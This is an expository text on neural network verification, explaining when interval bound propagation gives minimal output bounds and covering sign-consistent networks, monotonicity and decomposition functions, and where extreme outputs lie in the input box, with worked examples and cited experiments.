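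In the first hidden layer, a positive unit has positive weights on the inputs at their upper ends and negative weights on those at their lower ends, so it reaches its upper bound at the chosen corner. A negative unit has weights of the opposite signs, so it reaches its lower bound there.

The same pattern repeats in the next layer. A positive unit there has positive weights on positive units, which are at their upper bounds, and negative weights on negative units, which are at their lower bounds, so by the criterion it is at its upper bound. Similarly, a negative unit is at its lower bound. This continues through the layers to the output, which counts as positive and is therefore at its upper bound. The opposite corner attains the output's lower bound.

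The proof works for any input box, so every sign-consistent network is propagation invariant. It doesn't use the slack, and biases don't affect it because they shift a unit's value and both its bounds equally.

Networks with non-negative weights are the simplest case, because all their paths are positive. Each layer's upper bounds then depend only on the previous layer's upper bounds, as the formulas in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks* (2021) show, and its lower bounds depend only on the previous layer's lower bounds. IBP is therefore equivalent to evaluating the network at the lowest and highest corners of the input box. Replacing every weight with its absolute value ensures non-negative weights, and *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) does this in the subnetworks of its architecture.

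A sign-consistent network may also have negative weights. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use networks such as

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)),

which is 0 for x below 0, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. The network has one path, and its two negative weights multiply to a positive sign. On [0, 2], IBP computes [0, 2] for the inner ReLU, [−1, 1] for 1 minus that, [0, 1] for the outer ReLU and finally [0, 1], the true range. The inner ReLU cuts off the values below 0, and the outer one cuts off those above 1.

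The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) computes the same function with one positive and one negative path. IBP bounds ReLU(x) by [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) by [0, 1], so it bounds their difference by [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. Baader and colleagues build exact networks for all monotone piecewise linear functions of one input on an interval by adding steps of the first form with different positions, widths and heights.

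### When sign consistency is necessary

The converse depends on the activation. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are strictly increasing, so a unit attains one of its bounds only if its pre-activation attains the corresponding bound. This requirement carries back through the layers to the inputs. The output attains its upper bound only if x_j = u_j for every input with a positive path to it and x_j = l_j for every input with a negative path. If an input has a range of positive width and paths of both signs to the output, no point in the box attains either output bound. For such activations, IBP is therefore exact on every box only if the network is sign-consistent.

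For example, if we replace the ReLUs in the small network with hyperbolic tangents, the bounds on y1 are no longer tight on the square. IBP gives bounds of about −1.93 and 1.93, while the true range is about −1.52 to 1.52.

IBP can be exact on every box even when a ReLU network is not sign-consistent. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−ReLU(x)) has a positive path through its first term and a negative path through its second. The second term is always 0 because −ReLU(x) is never positive. IBP gives it the bounds [0, 0], so the negative path does not loosen the output bounds.

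A weaker condition is still necessary for IBP to be exact. If no pre-activation is exactly 0 at an input point, then on a small enough box around it, IBP finds every unit either active throughout or inactive throughout, so the network behaves like a linear one made of the active paths. If IBP is exact on this box, then for each input-output pair, all active paths must have the same sign. In the small network at (0.75, 0), both hidden units are active and the paths from x1 to y1 have different signs, so IBP is loose on all small boxes around this point with positive width in x1.

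Checking this condition at every such input is not enough. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, has only one active path at any x other than 0. But on [−1, 1], IBP gives [0, 2] instead of [0, 1], because it adds the two units' maximum values of 1, even though one unit reaches 1 at x = 1 and the other at x = −1.

### The sign condition for linear networks

Mao and colleagues prove a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for deep linear networks, which consist of linear layers without activations between them. Such a network computes the same function as a single matrix, but IBP still treats its layers one at a time. For two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2 and an input box of radius r,

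minimal radius = |W2 W1| r, IBP radius = |W2| |W1| r.

The minimal box and the IBP box have the same centre. The minimal radius follows from the one-layer rule for the combined matrix W2 W1. Positive and negative paths can cancel when the matrices are multiplied first, but IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this. For the small network without ReLUs, W2 W1 has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), while every entry of |W2| |W1| is 2. On the square, each output therefore has a minimal radius of 2 and an IBP radius of 4.

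Entry (i, j) of W2 W1 is the sum of the products (W2)_ik (W1)_kj over the hidden units k, with one product for each path from input j to output i. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of this sum equals the sum of the absolute values exactly when no two products have opposite signs. A two-layer linear network is therefore propagation invariant if and only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have opposite signs. The same argument applies to deeper linear networks, with longer paths. The position of the box doesn't matter, unlike for ReLU networks, because the two radii depend only on the weights and r.

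Multiplying the matrices first can give unsound bounds in a ReLU network. Alsubaihi and colleagues do this for an affine layer, a ReLU layer and another affine layer, after removing the hidden units whose upper bound is negative. They prove that the resulting bounds contain the true ones in expectation for random weights and high-dimensional inputs. However, for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the method keeps both units, adds the path weights 1 and −1, and returns [0, 0], although the true range is [0, 1].

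The sign condition also matters for linear recurrences. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) analyses a classifier that reads a sequence of input vectors u_t and updates its state by x_t = A x_(t−1) + B u_t. An attacker may change each input coordinate by at most δ. Thapliyal computes a box for each state from the previous state's box and calls the method exact because the system is linear. The method is exact for one step, but several steps form a deep linear network, so whether it is exact over several steps depends on the signs of the network's paths.

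Suppose that A is 0.45 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), that B is the identity and that the starting state is known. After three steps, the changes to the last, second and first inputs contribute δ, 0.9δ and 0.405δ to the true radius of each state coordinate, for a total of 2.305δ. IBP does not account for a cancellation in A² and counts 0.81δ for the first input, so its radius is 2.71δ. As the sequence gets longer, the true radius approaches about 3.19δ and the IBP radius approaches 10δ. This A satisfies the paper's contraction condition, which requires the absolute values in each row to sum to less than 1. The certificates remain sound, but the method is incomplete. If A is diagonal, each input coordinate at each step has at most one path to each state coordinate, and the state boxes are exact.

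### How many signs are free

Mao and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues (2022) with observing that non-negative weights make IBP exact, but note that this restriction makes networks less expressive and worsens their performance. The sign condition allows negative weights but is still very restrictive when all the weights are non-zero.

Consider two inputs j and j′ and two outputs i and i′ of a two-layer linear network. Every hidden unit k connects them by four paths. If we multiply the four path products, each of the four weights involved appears twice, so the result is a square:

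((W2)_ik (W2)_i′k (W1)_kj (W1)_kj′)² > 0.

An even number of the four paths must therefore be negative. In a propagation-invariant network, each path has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W2 W1, because paths don't cancel. So each two-by-two block of W2 W1, formed from any two rows and any two columns, has an even number of negative entries, and three of its signs determine the fourth. For example, W2 W1 cannot have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), however many hidden units we use.

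With d inputs and d outputs, W2 W1 has d² signs. Mao and colleagues show that when the condition holds, the 2d − 1 signs in one row and one column determine the rest. The sign of entry (i, j) is the product of the signs of entries (1, 1), (1, j) and (i, 1). For d = 10, only 19 of the 100 signs are free, so one in 2⁸¹ sign patterns satisfies the condition.

We can also count how many individual weight signs we can choose freely. With h hidden units, the two layers have 2dh weights. We can choose all 2d signs for the first hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Every other hidden unit must have the same path signs, so its weights have either the same signs as the first unit's or all the opposite ones. Each of the other h − 1 units therefore adds one free choice, for a total of 2d + h − 1. With d = h = 10, we can choose 29 of the 200 signs.

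Zero weights loosen these limits because they remove paths. If W2 is the identity matrix, each hidden unit feeds only one output, so there is at most one path from any input to any output. The network is then propagation invariant for every choice of W1, including the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

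## Minimal bounds from two corners: monotone functions and Jacobian signs

Sign consistency is a condition on the weights, but a network with mixed weight signs can still have an output that only rises or only falls as each input increases on a given box. Evaluating the network at two opposite corners of the box then gives the output's minimal interval, even where IBP is loose.

### Why two corners are enough

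Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. Suppose each partial derivative of output f_i is either never negative or never positive on the input box. The upper corner has x_j = u_j for each input j whose derivative is never negative, and x_j = l_j for each input j whose derivative is never positive. The lower corner is the opposite corner of the box.

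Moving the coordinates of any input in the box to the upper corner one at a time never lowers f_i, so the upper corner attains the maximum. Likewise, the lower corner attains the minimum. Both bounds have witnesses, so the interval from f_i(lower corner) to f_i(upper corner) is minimal. Each output needs two corners, which may differ between outputs, so a network with m outputs needs at most 2m evaluations.

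The argument also holds for ReLU, even though ReLU has no derivative at 0. *Interval Observer Synthesis for Locally Lipschitz Nonlinear Dynamical Systems via Mixed-Monotone Decompositions* (2022) states the sign condition for the generalized Jacobian, which at a kink includes the slopes of all the adjoining linear pieces. Each move crosses finitely many linear pieces of a ReLU network, so if the output doesn't decrease on any of them, it doesn't decrease over the whole move.

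On the box where x1 ranges over [0.5, 1] and x2 over [−0.25, 0.25], the small network's x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [0.25, 1.25], so both hidden units are active and y1 = 2·x2. The partial derivatives of y1 are 0 and 2, so y1 reaches its maximum of 0.5 at the corner (1, 0.25) and its minimum of −0.5 at the opposite corner (0.5, −0.25). The minimal interval is therefore [−0.5, 0.5]. IBP subtracts [0.25, 1.25] from itself and returns [−1, 1], which is twice as wide.

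Away from kinks, each partial derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over the active paths, with each path contributing the product of its weights. In a sign-consistent network, these products never have opposite signs, so the two-corner rule works on every box. Here, the two paths from x1 to y1 contribute 1 and −1, so the network is not sign-consistent, but the rule still works because they cancel exactly.

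### Finding the signs

To apply the rule, we need the sign of each derivative on the whole box. Wang and colleagues also use interval arithmetic to bound the derivatives. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is never negative on the box, slope 0 if its input is never positive, and a slope in [0, 1] otherwise. ReluVal multiplies these slope intervals by the weights, going backwards from the output to the inputs.

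On the full square, both slopes in the small network, s1 and s2, are undecided. This gives:

| Derivative | Formula | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y1 with respect to x1 | s1 − s2 | [−1, 1] |
| y1 with respect to x2 | s1 + s2 | [0, 2] |
| y2 with respect to x1 | s1 + s2 | [0, 2] |
| y2 with respect to x2 | s1 − s2 | [−1, 1] |

Each output has one derivative whose sign is known and one whose sign is not. In deeper networks, the intervals computed for the derivatives can be loose for the same reasons as IBP's bounds on the outputs, so a derivative may keep one sign even though its interval contains both positive and negative values.

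Knowing even one sign is useful. If an output is monotone in one input, ReluVal replaces that input's interval with its two endpoints, because no value in between can violate a property unless an endpoint does too. For the small network, this is enough to recover the minimal interval [0, 2] for y2. Since y2 never falls as x1 rises, its maximum lies on the edge x1 = 1 and its minimum on the edge x1 = −1. When x1 = 1, the hidden units are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, both non-negative, so y2 = 2 everywhere on that edge. When x1 = −1, both hidden units are 0, so y2 = 0. Here, fixing x1 at an endpoint determines which ReLUs are active, but in a larger network fixing one input may determine very few of them.

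### Meyer's method for undecided signs

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, adapts to neural networks the technique mentioned earlier, with two corners and an error term. Suppose the derivative of f_i with respect to x_j lies in [a_j, b_j]. The method has three steps:

1. Take the midpoint of [a_j, b_j] and choose the corners as if the derivative had the midpoint's sign everywhere.
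2. If the interval contains both signs, let e_j be the smaller of |a_j| and |b_j|. Otherwise, let e_j = 0.
3. Evaluate f_i at the two corners, then lower the lower value and raise the upper value by E, the sum of e_j(u_j − l_j) over all inputs.

To see why this is sound, consider an input x_j with a positive midpoint. As x_j rises to u_j, the output may fall, but at a rate of at most e_j and over a distance of at most u_j − l_j. Moving this input to its value at the upper corner therefore lowers the output by at most e_j(u_j − l_j), and the same holds for inputs with a negative midpoint. Over all inputs, f_i exceeds its value at the upper corner by at most E. The lower bound works the same way.

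The interval is at most 2E wider than the minimal one, because the two corner values differ by at most the minimal width. If E = 0, the interval is minimal.

For y1 on the full square, the derivative with respect to x2 is never negative, but the one with respect to x1 lies in [−1, 1], whose midpoint is 0. Meyer's rule then allows either choice, and the error term is E = 1 × 2 = 2 either way.

| Sign assumed for x1 | y1 at the lower corner | y1 at the upper corner | Interval after widening |
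| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0 at (−1, −1) | 2 at (1, 1) | [−2, 4] |
| Negative | −2 at (1, −1) | 0 at (−1, 1) | [−4, 2] |

Both intervals are sound, so their intersection, [−2, 2], is also sound, and it is minimal. Neither choice gives both bounds alone, because y1 attains them at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are not opposite corners. Meyer (2023) always treats a midpoint of 0 as positive, which gives only [−2, 4].

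The same trick fails for y2. Both choices give [−2, 4], while the minimal interval is [0, 2].

### "Tightest" over all partial networks

The derivative intervals of a whole deep network tend to be wide, which makes E large, but working one layer at a time loses information about how the hidden units depend on the inputs. Meyer therefore intersects the boxes from all L(L + 1)/2 runs of consecutive layers in an L-layer network. He claims that the result is the tightest box his method can produce from any division of the network into such runs.

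That comparison is only between boxes from one method and doesn't involve the image. The small network has three runs: the hidden layer, the output layer, and both together. Applying the first two in sequence gives the IBP box [−2, 2] × [0, 4]. The whole network gives [−2, 4] for each output, so the intersection is still the IBP box, which is the tightest box the method can give but is not minimal.

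Meyer's experiments also produced many boxes that were not minimal. He compared his method with IBP and with CROWN, which, like DeepPoly, uses linear bounds on the activations. He measured each box by the Euclidean norm of its vector of widths. On 10,000 small random ReLU networks with up to five layers, his box was strictly tighter than IBP's in 73% of cases and never looser. On 1,000 larger networks with five to ten layers, his box was never strictly tighter than IBP's, and CROWN's box was smaller than his in 99.9% of cases. The minimal box has the smallest norm of any enclosing box, so Meyer's box was not minimal in those cases.

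The results were better on trained networks. Meyer took three classifiers of handwritten digits with two, four and six hidden layers and let each pixel of 250 pictures vary by 0.03. His boxes were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than IBP's. They were at least as tight as CROWN's on 70.4% of the pictures for the shallowest network, but on only 15.6% for the deepest. Computing each box took 15 to 69 seconds on average, compared with about 0.02 seconds for IBP.

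The method's main advantage is that it works with any Lipschitz-continuous activation, including non-monotone ones such as SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)). To add an activation to Meyer's tool, a user supplies the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest.

### Decomposition functions

Control theorists have a general framework for bounds from two corners. A decomposition function of f is a function g(x, y) of two inputs that never falls as x rises, never rises as y rises, and satisfies g(x, x) = f(x). A function that has one is called mixed monotone. For any x between the lowest corner l and the highest corner u of a box,

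g(l, u) ≤ g(x, x) = f(x) ≤ g(u, l).

The two evaluations of g therefore enclose f on the whole box. If f has constant derivative signs, we can build g by using x for the inputs in which f increases and y for those in which it decreases. For ReLU(x1 − x2), this gives g(x, y) = ReLU(x1 − y2). *Optimal Dynamic Control of Bounded Jacobian Discrete-Time Systems via Interval Observers* (2025) encodes this choice for each output in a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The resulting bounds are the values of f at two corners of the box, so they are minimal.

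IBP fits the same framework. An affine layer has the decomposition function W⁺x + W⁻y + b, and ReLU has ReLU(x). Tahir (2023), in *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions*, proves that if g1 and g2 are decomposition functions of f1 and f2, then g1(g2(x, y), g2(y, x)) is a decomposition function of f1(f2(x)). Composing the layers' decomposition functions and evaluating the result at the corners gives IBP's endpoint formulas. For the small network's second output, the composition is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − y2), which gives an upper bound of 2 + 2 = 4 on the square. Composing the layers' tightest decomposition functions therefore does not always give the tightest one for the network.

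A tightest decomposition function always exists when f has a minimum and maximum on every box. For a function of one input, Tahir defines it as the minimum of f on [x, y] if x ≤ y and the maximum of f on [y, x] if x > y. Evaluating it at (l, u) and (u, l) gives the minimal interval by definition, but requires solving the original optimization problem. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) proves a similar existence result for continuous-time systems. People use looser decomposition functions because neither result makes the minimal box easy to compute.

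Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, construct two decomposition functions. The first uses bounds on the derivatives and adds linear terms large enough to cancel any slope of the wrong sign, which gives bounds of the same form as Meyer's. The second uses the total variation V(x), the sum of the sizes of all the rises and falls of f from the left end of the interval up to x. V never falls and f − V never rises, so g(x, y) = V(x) + f(y) − V(y) is a decomposition function.

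For f(x) = x² on [−1, 1], the derivative bounds give [−3, 5] and the total variation gives [−1, 3]. The minimal interval is [0, 1]. Yang and colleagues also give an example where the derivative bounds are tighter. For f(x) = −x, they are exact because the derivative has a constant sign, while the total variation gives an interval three times as wide.

We can always intersect the intervals from two decomposition functions. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) combines the two functions piecewise into one that gives bounds at least as tight as the intersection on the reachable states of a dynamical system.

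### Networks built as a difference of monotone networks

Instead of looking for a decomposition function after training, Fingerhut and colleagues build one into the network. Their October 2026 architecture computes

Φ(x) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x),

where Φ₊ and Φ₋ are subnetworks with non-negative weights, so neither ever falls as an input rises. The decomposition function is Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(y), and the output on a box with corners l and u lies in

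[Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u), Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l)].

Evaluating both subnetworks at both corners is enough to compute the output bounds. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, so the subnetworks also use the concave function −ReLU(−t) and the hyperbolic tangent.

IBP returns the same box on this architecture. It computes the exact intervals for Φ₊ and Φ₋ separately, then subtracts one from the other. The upper bound is therefore tight only if a single input both maximizes Φ₊ and minimizes Φ₋, as in the criterion for attained bounds.

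Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its image is [0, 1]. They write it as a difference in two ways:

| Φ₊(x) | Φ₋(x) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 2·max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

In the first version, Φ₊ keeps rising after x = 1, so Φ₋ must rise twice as fast to offset it. The second version removes this extra rise and halves the width of the box. Its upper bound is tight, with witness x = 1, but no input attains its lower bound of −1.

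### A lower bound on the width

No other choice of Φ₊ and Φ₋ gives a narrower interval for this function. Fingerhut and colleagues prove this with a version of total variation that also works for several inputs. A chain is a sequence of inputs x0 ≤ x1 ≤ … ≤ xp in the box, in which no coordinate ever decreases. The variation ν of an output is the supremum, over all chains, of

|Φ(x1) − Φ(x0)| + … + |Φ(xp) − Φ(x(p−1))|.

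The theorem is that the interval for this output is at least ν wide. Its width is

[Φ₊(u) − Φ₊(l)] + [Φ₋(u) − Φ₋(l)],

the total rise of Φ₊ plus the total rise of Φ₋. At each step of a chain, neither subnetwork falls, so Φ changes by at most the sum of their rises in that step. Adding up the steps, the changes in Φ along the chain total at most the rises of Φ₊ and Φ₋ from x0 to xp. These are at most their rises from l to u, which sum to the interval's width. This holds for every chain, so ν is at most the width.

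Some pair of monotone functions always achieves this bound. Let V(x) be the variation of Φ on the box from l to x, and take

Φ₊ = (V + Φ)/2 and Φ₋ = (V − Φ)/2.

Their difference is Φ. From any x to a higher x′, V grows by at least |Φ(x′) − Φ(x)|, because we can extend any chain that ends by x with a step from x to x′. So neither function ever falls. Their sum is V, which rises from 0 at l to ν at u, so the interval is exactly ν wide. (A network of fixed size may only be able to approximate these two functions.)

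For 1 − |x − 1|, the chain 0, 1, 2 gives |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2. Every interval from this architecture is therefore at least 2 wide, and the best one is twice as wide as the minimal interval [0, 1]. The formulas for the best pair give min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0), the second version in the table. With one input, the variation equals the width of the image only where the function is monotone, so the architecture can give the minimal interval only there.

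With several inputs, a function can be monotone in each one and still have no tight enclosure from a difference of two non-decreasing functions. On [0, 1] × [0, 1], the single unit ReLU(x1 − x2) never falls with x1 and never rises with x2. Its image is [0, 1], and both IBP and the two-corner rule give this interval exactly. But the outputs along the chain (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) are 0, 1 and 0, so ν is at least 2, and any difference of two non-decreasing functions gives an interval at least 2 wide. The decomposition function ReLU(x1 − y2) gives a tighter interval because it isn't a difference of one function of x and one function of y. Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge that more general decomposition functions can be tighter and leave them to future work.

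### Experiments with the architecture

In the main experiment, Fingerhut and colleagues trained five networks of each depth to approximate sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x on [−3, 3], a curve with six local extrema. The training did not reward tight boxes. They bounded each network's output on 100 input intervals of radius 0.05, using IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN, zonotopes and their own method. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope that can track linear relations between units.

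They divided the average width of the computed interval by the average width of the image. This ratio is the inverse of propagation tightness, so 1 is again the best possible value.

| Layers | Two corners or IBP | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

At eight layers, the two-corner intervals were tighter than those from CROWN and zonotopes, and α-CROWN's intervals were almost exact. Evaluating the network at the two corners took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 54 for CROWN and 4,330 for α-CROWN. IBP took 2.35 milliseconds to compute the same interval as the two corners, but the measurements don't separate the time spent on arithmetic from the software library's overhead.

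The exact image was unavailable, so the denominator came from 800 sampled inputs per interval plus the corners. Sampling can make the denominator too small but never too large, so the true ratios are no larger than the reported ones.

The 1.05 ratio varies considerably with training. In another experiment, Fingerhut and colleagues trained ten eight-layer networks on the same curve, again without rewarding tightness, and the average ratio at the same radius was 1.19. The short input intervals also help keep the ratio low. An interval of radius 0.05 contains one of the curve's six extrema only if its centre is within 0.05 of it, as it is for about a tenth of the domain. On most of the other intervals, a network that follows the curve closely is monotone, so the variation bound allows a ratio of 1. Where an interval does contain an extremum, the curve is nearly flat and its image is small, so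 that interval has little effect on a ratio of averages.

The two-corner method can beat IBP when a subnetwork is monotone for some reason other than the signs of its weights. Fingerhut and colleagues also tried subnetworks that add a rising linear function to a network with a limited Lipschitz constant, which guarantees that the sum never falls. IBP's intervals were 1.49 times as wide as the two-corner intervals at two layers and 1.15 times as wide at eight. These networks were much less accurate at eight layers, however, with an R² of 0.75 compared with 0.996 for non-negative weights. (R² is the share of the variation in the targets that a model explains.)

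### Training for tighter boxes

The width of the two-corner box is an explicit function of the network's weights, so training can reduce it directly. Fingerhut and colleagues add a penalty of β times the sum of the box's side lengths to the squared prediction error, using input boxes of radius 0.2 around training points.

They tested this on three-layer networks and averaged the results over three training runs. One task was the curve above, and the other was to predict the fill levels of two connected water tanks one time step ahead.

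| β | Curve: R² | Curve: width ratio | Tanks: R² | Tanks: width ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.821 | 0.9999 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.024 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.9985 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removed almost all the excess width with little or no loss of accuracy. The tanks are an easy case because, for a constant inflow, raising the current fill levels never lowers the next ones. A network can therefore represent this function with Φ₊ alone, and its box is then minimal.

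Once the ratio reaches 1, a better choice of Φ₊ and Φ₋ cannot shrink the box. A larger penalty can then only make the function itself vary less, which makes predictions less accurate. As β rose from 0.05 to 1, R² on the tanks fell from 0.9985 to 0.865 while the width ratio stayed at 1.000.

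## Where in the input box the extreme outputs lie

The two-corner rule works because monotone outputs reach their extreme values at corners of the input box. Other outputs may reach theirs on an edge or face, or inside the box, so checking only the corners, or even the whole boundary, can miss them.

### A maximum in the middle of the box

The function

f(x1, x2) = 1 − |x1| − |x2|

is a ReLU network with four hidden units, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). On the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the range we find depends on which inputs we check:

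| Inputs checked | Values of f |
| --- | --- |
| The four corners | −1 only |
| The whole boundary | [−1, 0] |
| The whole square | [−1, 1] |

On the boundary, one input is 1 or −1 and f equals minus the absolute value of the other, so f ranges over [−1, 0]. f is positive, and so lies outside this interval, wherever |x1| + |x2| < 1, which is half of the square. It reaches its maximum of 1 only at (0, 0).

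Boundary inputs can still be witnesses. Neither absolute value exceeds 1, so −1 is a sound lower bound, and the corner (1, 1) attains it, which proves it minimal. But boundary values alone can't prove that a bound is sound, because f could go outside the bound in the interior. They also can't prove that a sound bound is loose. IBP gives [−3, 1] for f, and no boundary input attains either end, but the upper bound is minimal and only the lower bound is loose.

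Boundary values can help prove soundness if we also know how fast the function changes. Changing one input by δ changes f by at most δ, and from any point of the square we can reach the boundary by changing one input by at most 1. Since f is at most 0 on the boundary, it is at most 1 everywhere in the square.

### Affine and convex functions

An affine function reaches both extremes at corners, which is why the one-layer rule is exact. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner. Every point of a box is a weighted average of the corners, and the function's value there is at most the same weighted average of the corner values, so that value can't exceed the largest corner value. The minimum may be in the interior, as for |x1| + |x2|. A concave function, such as f above, reaches its minimum at a corner, and its maximum may be in the interior.

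The small network's second output, y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is convex, so its maximum over the square is at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so these four evaluations prove that 2 is the minimal upper bound.

According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a network is convex if all weights after the first layer are non-negative. This applies to networks whose units output the larger of two affine functions, which include ReLU units, because sums with non-negative weights and maxima both preserve convexity. The first layer's weights may have any sign, so a convex network need not be sign-consistent.

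For a convex ReLU network, the lower bound is easier to compute than the upper bound. We can replace each equation h = ReLU(z) with the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The later weights are non-negative, so raising h never lowers the output. The minimum therefore stays the same, and a linear program can find it. The upper bound is the largest output at any corner of the input box, and a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10²³⁶ for a picture with 784 pixels. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) uses the corner values to bound a convex network from above and notes that the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of inputs, not the number of neurons.

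*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses corners to build test problems with known answers. The true class always scores 0, and each rival's score is a convex sum of ReLUs minus a constant large enough to guarantee a chosen margin. Only a few inputs affect the scores, so only a few corners need checking. The construction can place every ReLU's kink at the centre of the input box, which leaves every unit undecided. Adding ReLUs makes the problem harder for verifiers, but the classifier stays robust, so a failure to prove robustness must come from the verifier.

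### The vertices of the linear regions

Most ReLU networks are neither convex nor concave, but they are affine on pieces of the input box. If we fix which hidden units are active, each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, and the inputs in the box that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) calls these polytopes linear regions.

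Every output of a ReLU network attains its maximum and minimum at vertices of these regions. An input that attains the maximum lies in some linear region. The output is affine on that region, so the maximum is a weighted average of the output's values at the region's vertices. This average can't exceed the largest of those values, so at least one vertex also attains the maximum. The same argument works for the minimum.

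For f, the kinks lie on the two axes and cut the square into four smaller squares with nine vertices. The output is −1 at the four corners, 0 at the midpoints of the four edges and 1 at the centre, so the range is [−1, 1]. For the small network, the kinks lie on the two diagonals, and the vertices are the four corners and (0, 0). The outputs there are (2, 2), (−2, 2) and, at the other three vertices, (0, 0), which confirms the minimal box found earlier. A complete list of vertices both proves soundness and supplies the witnesses.

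With n inputs, a vertex satisfies n independent equations, each of which either puts an input at an end of its range or sets a hidden unit's pre-activation to 0. A network with N hidden units has at most N equations of the second kind, so each extreme has a witness with at most N inputs strictly inside their ranges. If N is less than n, that witness is on the boundary of the input box. This guarantee does not cover networks where N is at least n, such as f, which has four hidden units and two inputs.

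The number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The function 1 − |x1| − … − |xn| has only 2n hidden units but 3ⁿ vertices, because each coordinate of a vertex can be −1, 0 or 1. With ten inputs, it has 59,049 vertices.

Depth can have the same effect with a single input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 1]. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 hidden units and produces 1,024 linear pieces. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that this exponential growth can make even finding the boundaries of individual regions intractable.

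*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) computes the vertices layer by layer. The kinks of the first layer are hyperplanes that divide the input space into regions. Within each region, the next layer's pre-activations are affine, so their kinks are again hyperplanes. The algorithm looks for new vertices one region at a time.

Computing exact bounds doesn't always require checking every linear region. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) splits the input set into convex polytopes whose images remain convex polytopes after every layer. A relaxation that treats the neurons of a layer together is exact on each polytope, so the lowest lower bound and highest upper bound across the polytopes are exact for the whole set. The small network needs no splitting, even though its input square contains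 four linear regions, because its pre-activations fill a diamond, which ReLU maps to the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both sets are convex.

*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) instead propagates a set of points whose convex hull contains every output. The network's outputs at the corners are not enough, since for f they are all −1.

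### Invertible networks reach their extremes on the boundary

A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. If a network with n inputs and n outputs is a homeomorphism from the input box to its image, every witness lies on the boundary of the input box.

By Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from an open set in n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image. If the network f is such a map on the interior of the box, it sends a small ball around any interior point x to a set that contains a small ball around f(x). In that ball, every output takes values both above and below its value at x, so no output reaches its maximum or minimum over the box at x.

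The boundary can't be reduced to the corners in the same way. The map

y1 = x1 − |x2|, y2 = x2

has the continuous inverse x2 = y2, x1 = y1 + |y2|. On the square, y1 is −2 or 0 at the corners, but its maximum is 1, at the midpoint (1, 0) of an edge. We can't apply the theorem again to that edge, because an edge has one free input and the map still has two outputs.

Propagating only the boundary doesn't guarantee a minimal box either. If IBP computes |x2| as ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2), it bounds y1 by [−3, 1] on the whole square. On the edge where x1 = −1, it gives [−3, −1], so the loose lower bound remains. Cutting this edge at x2 = 0 gives [−2, −1] on both halves, and the union of the bounds from all the edges is then the minimal interval [−2, 1].

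### Set-boundary analysis

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) turned this property into a verification method in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*. They enclose the network's outputs on the input boundary with any sound method and report that the network is safe if the enclosure lies in the safe set.

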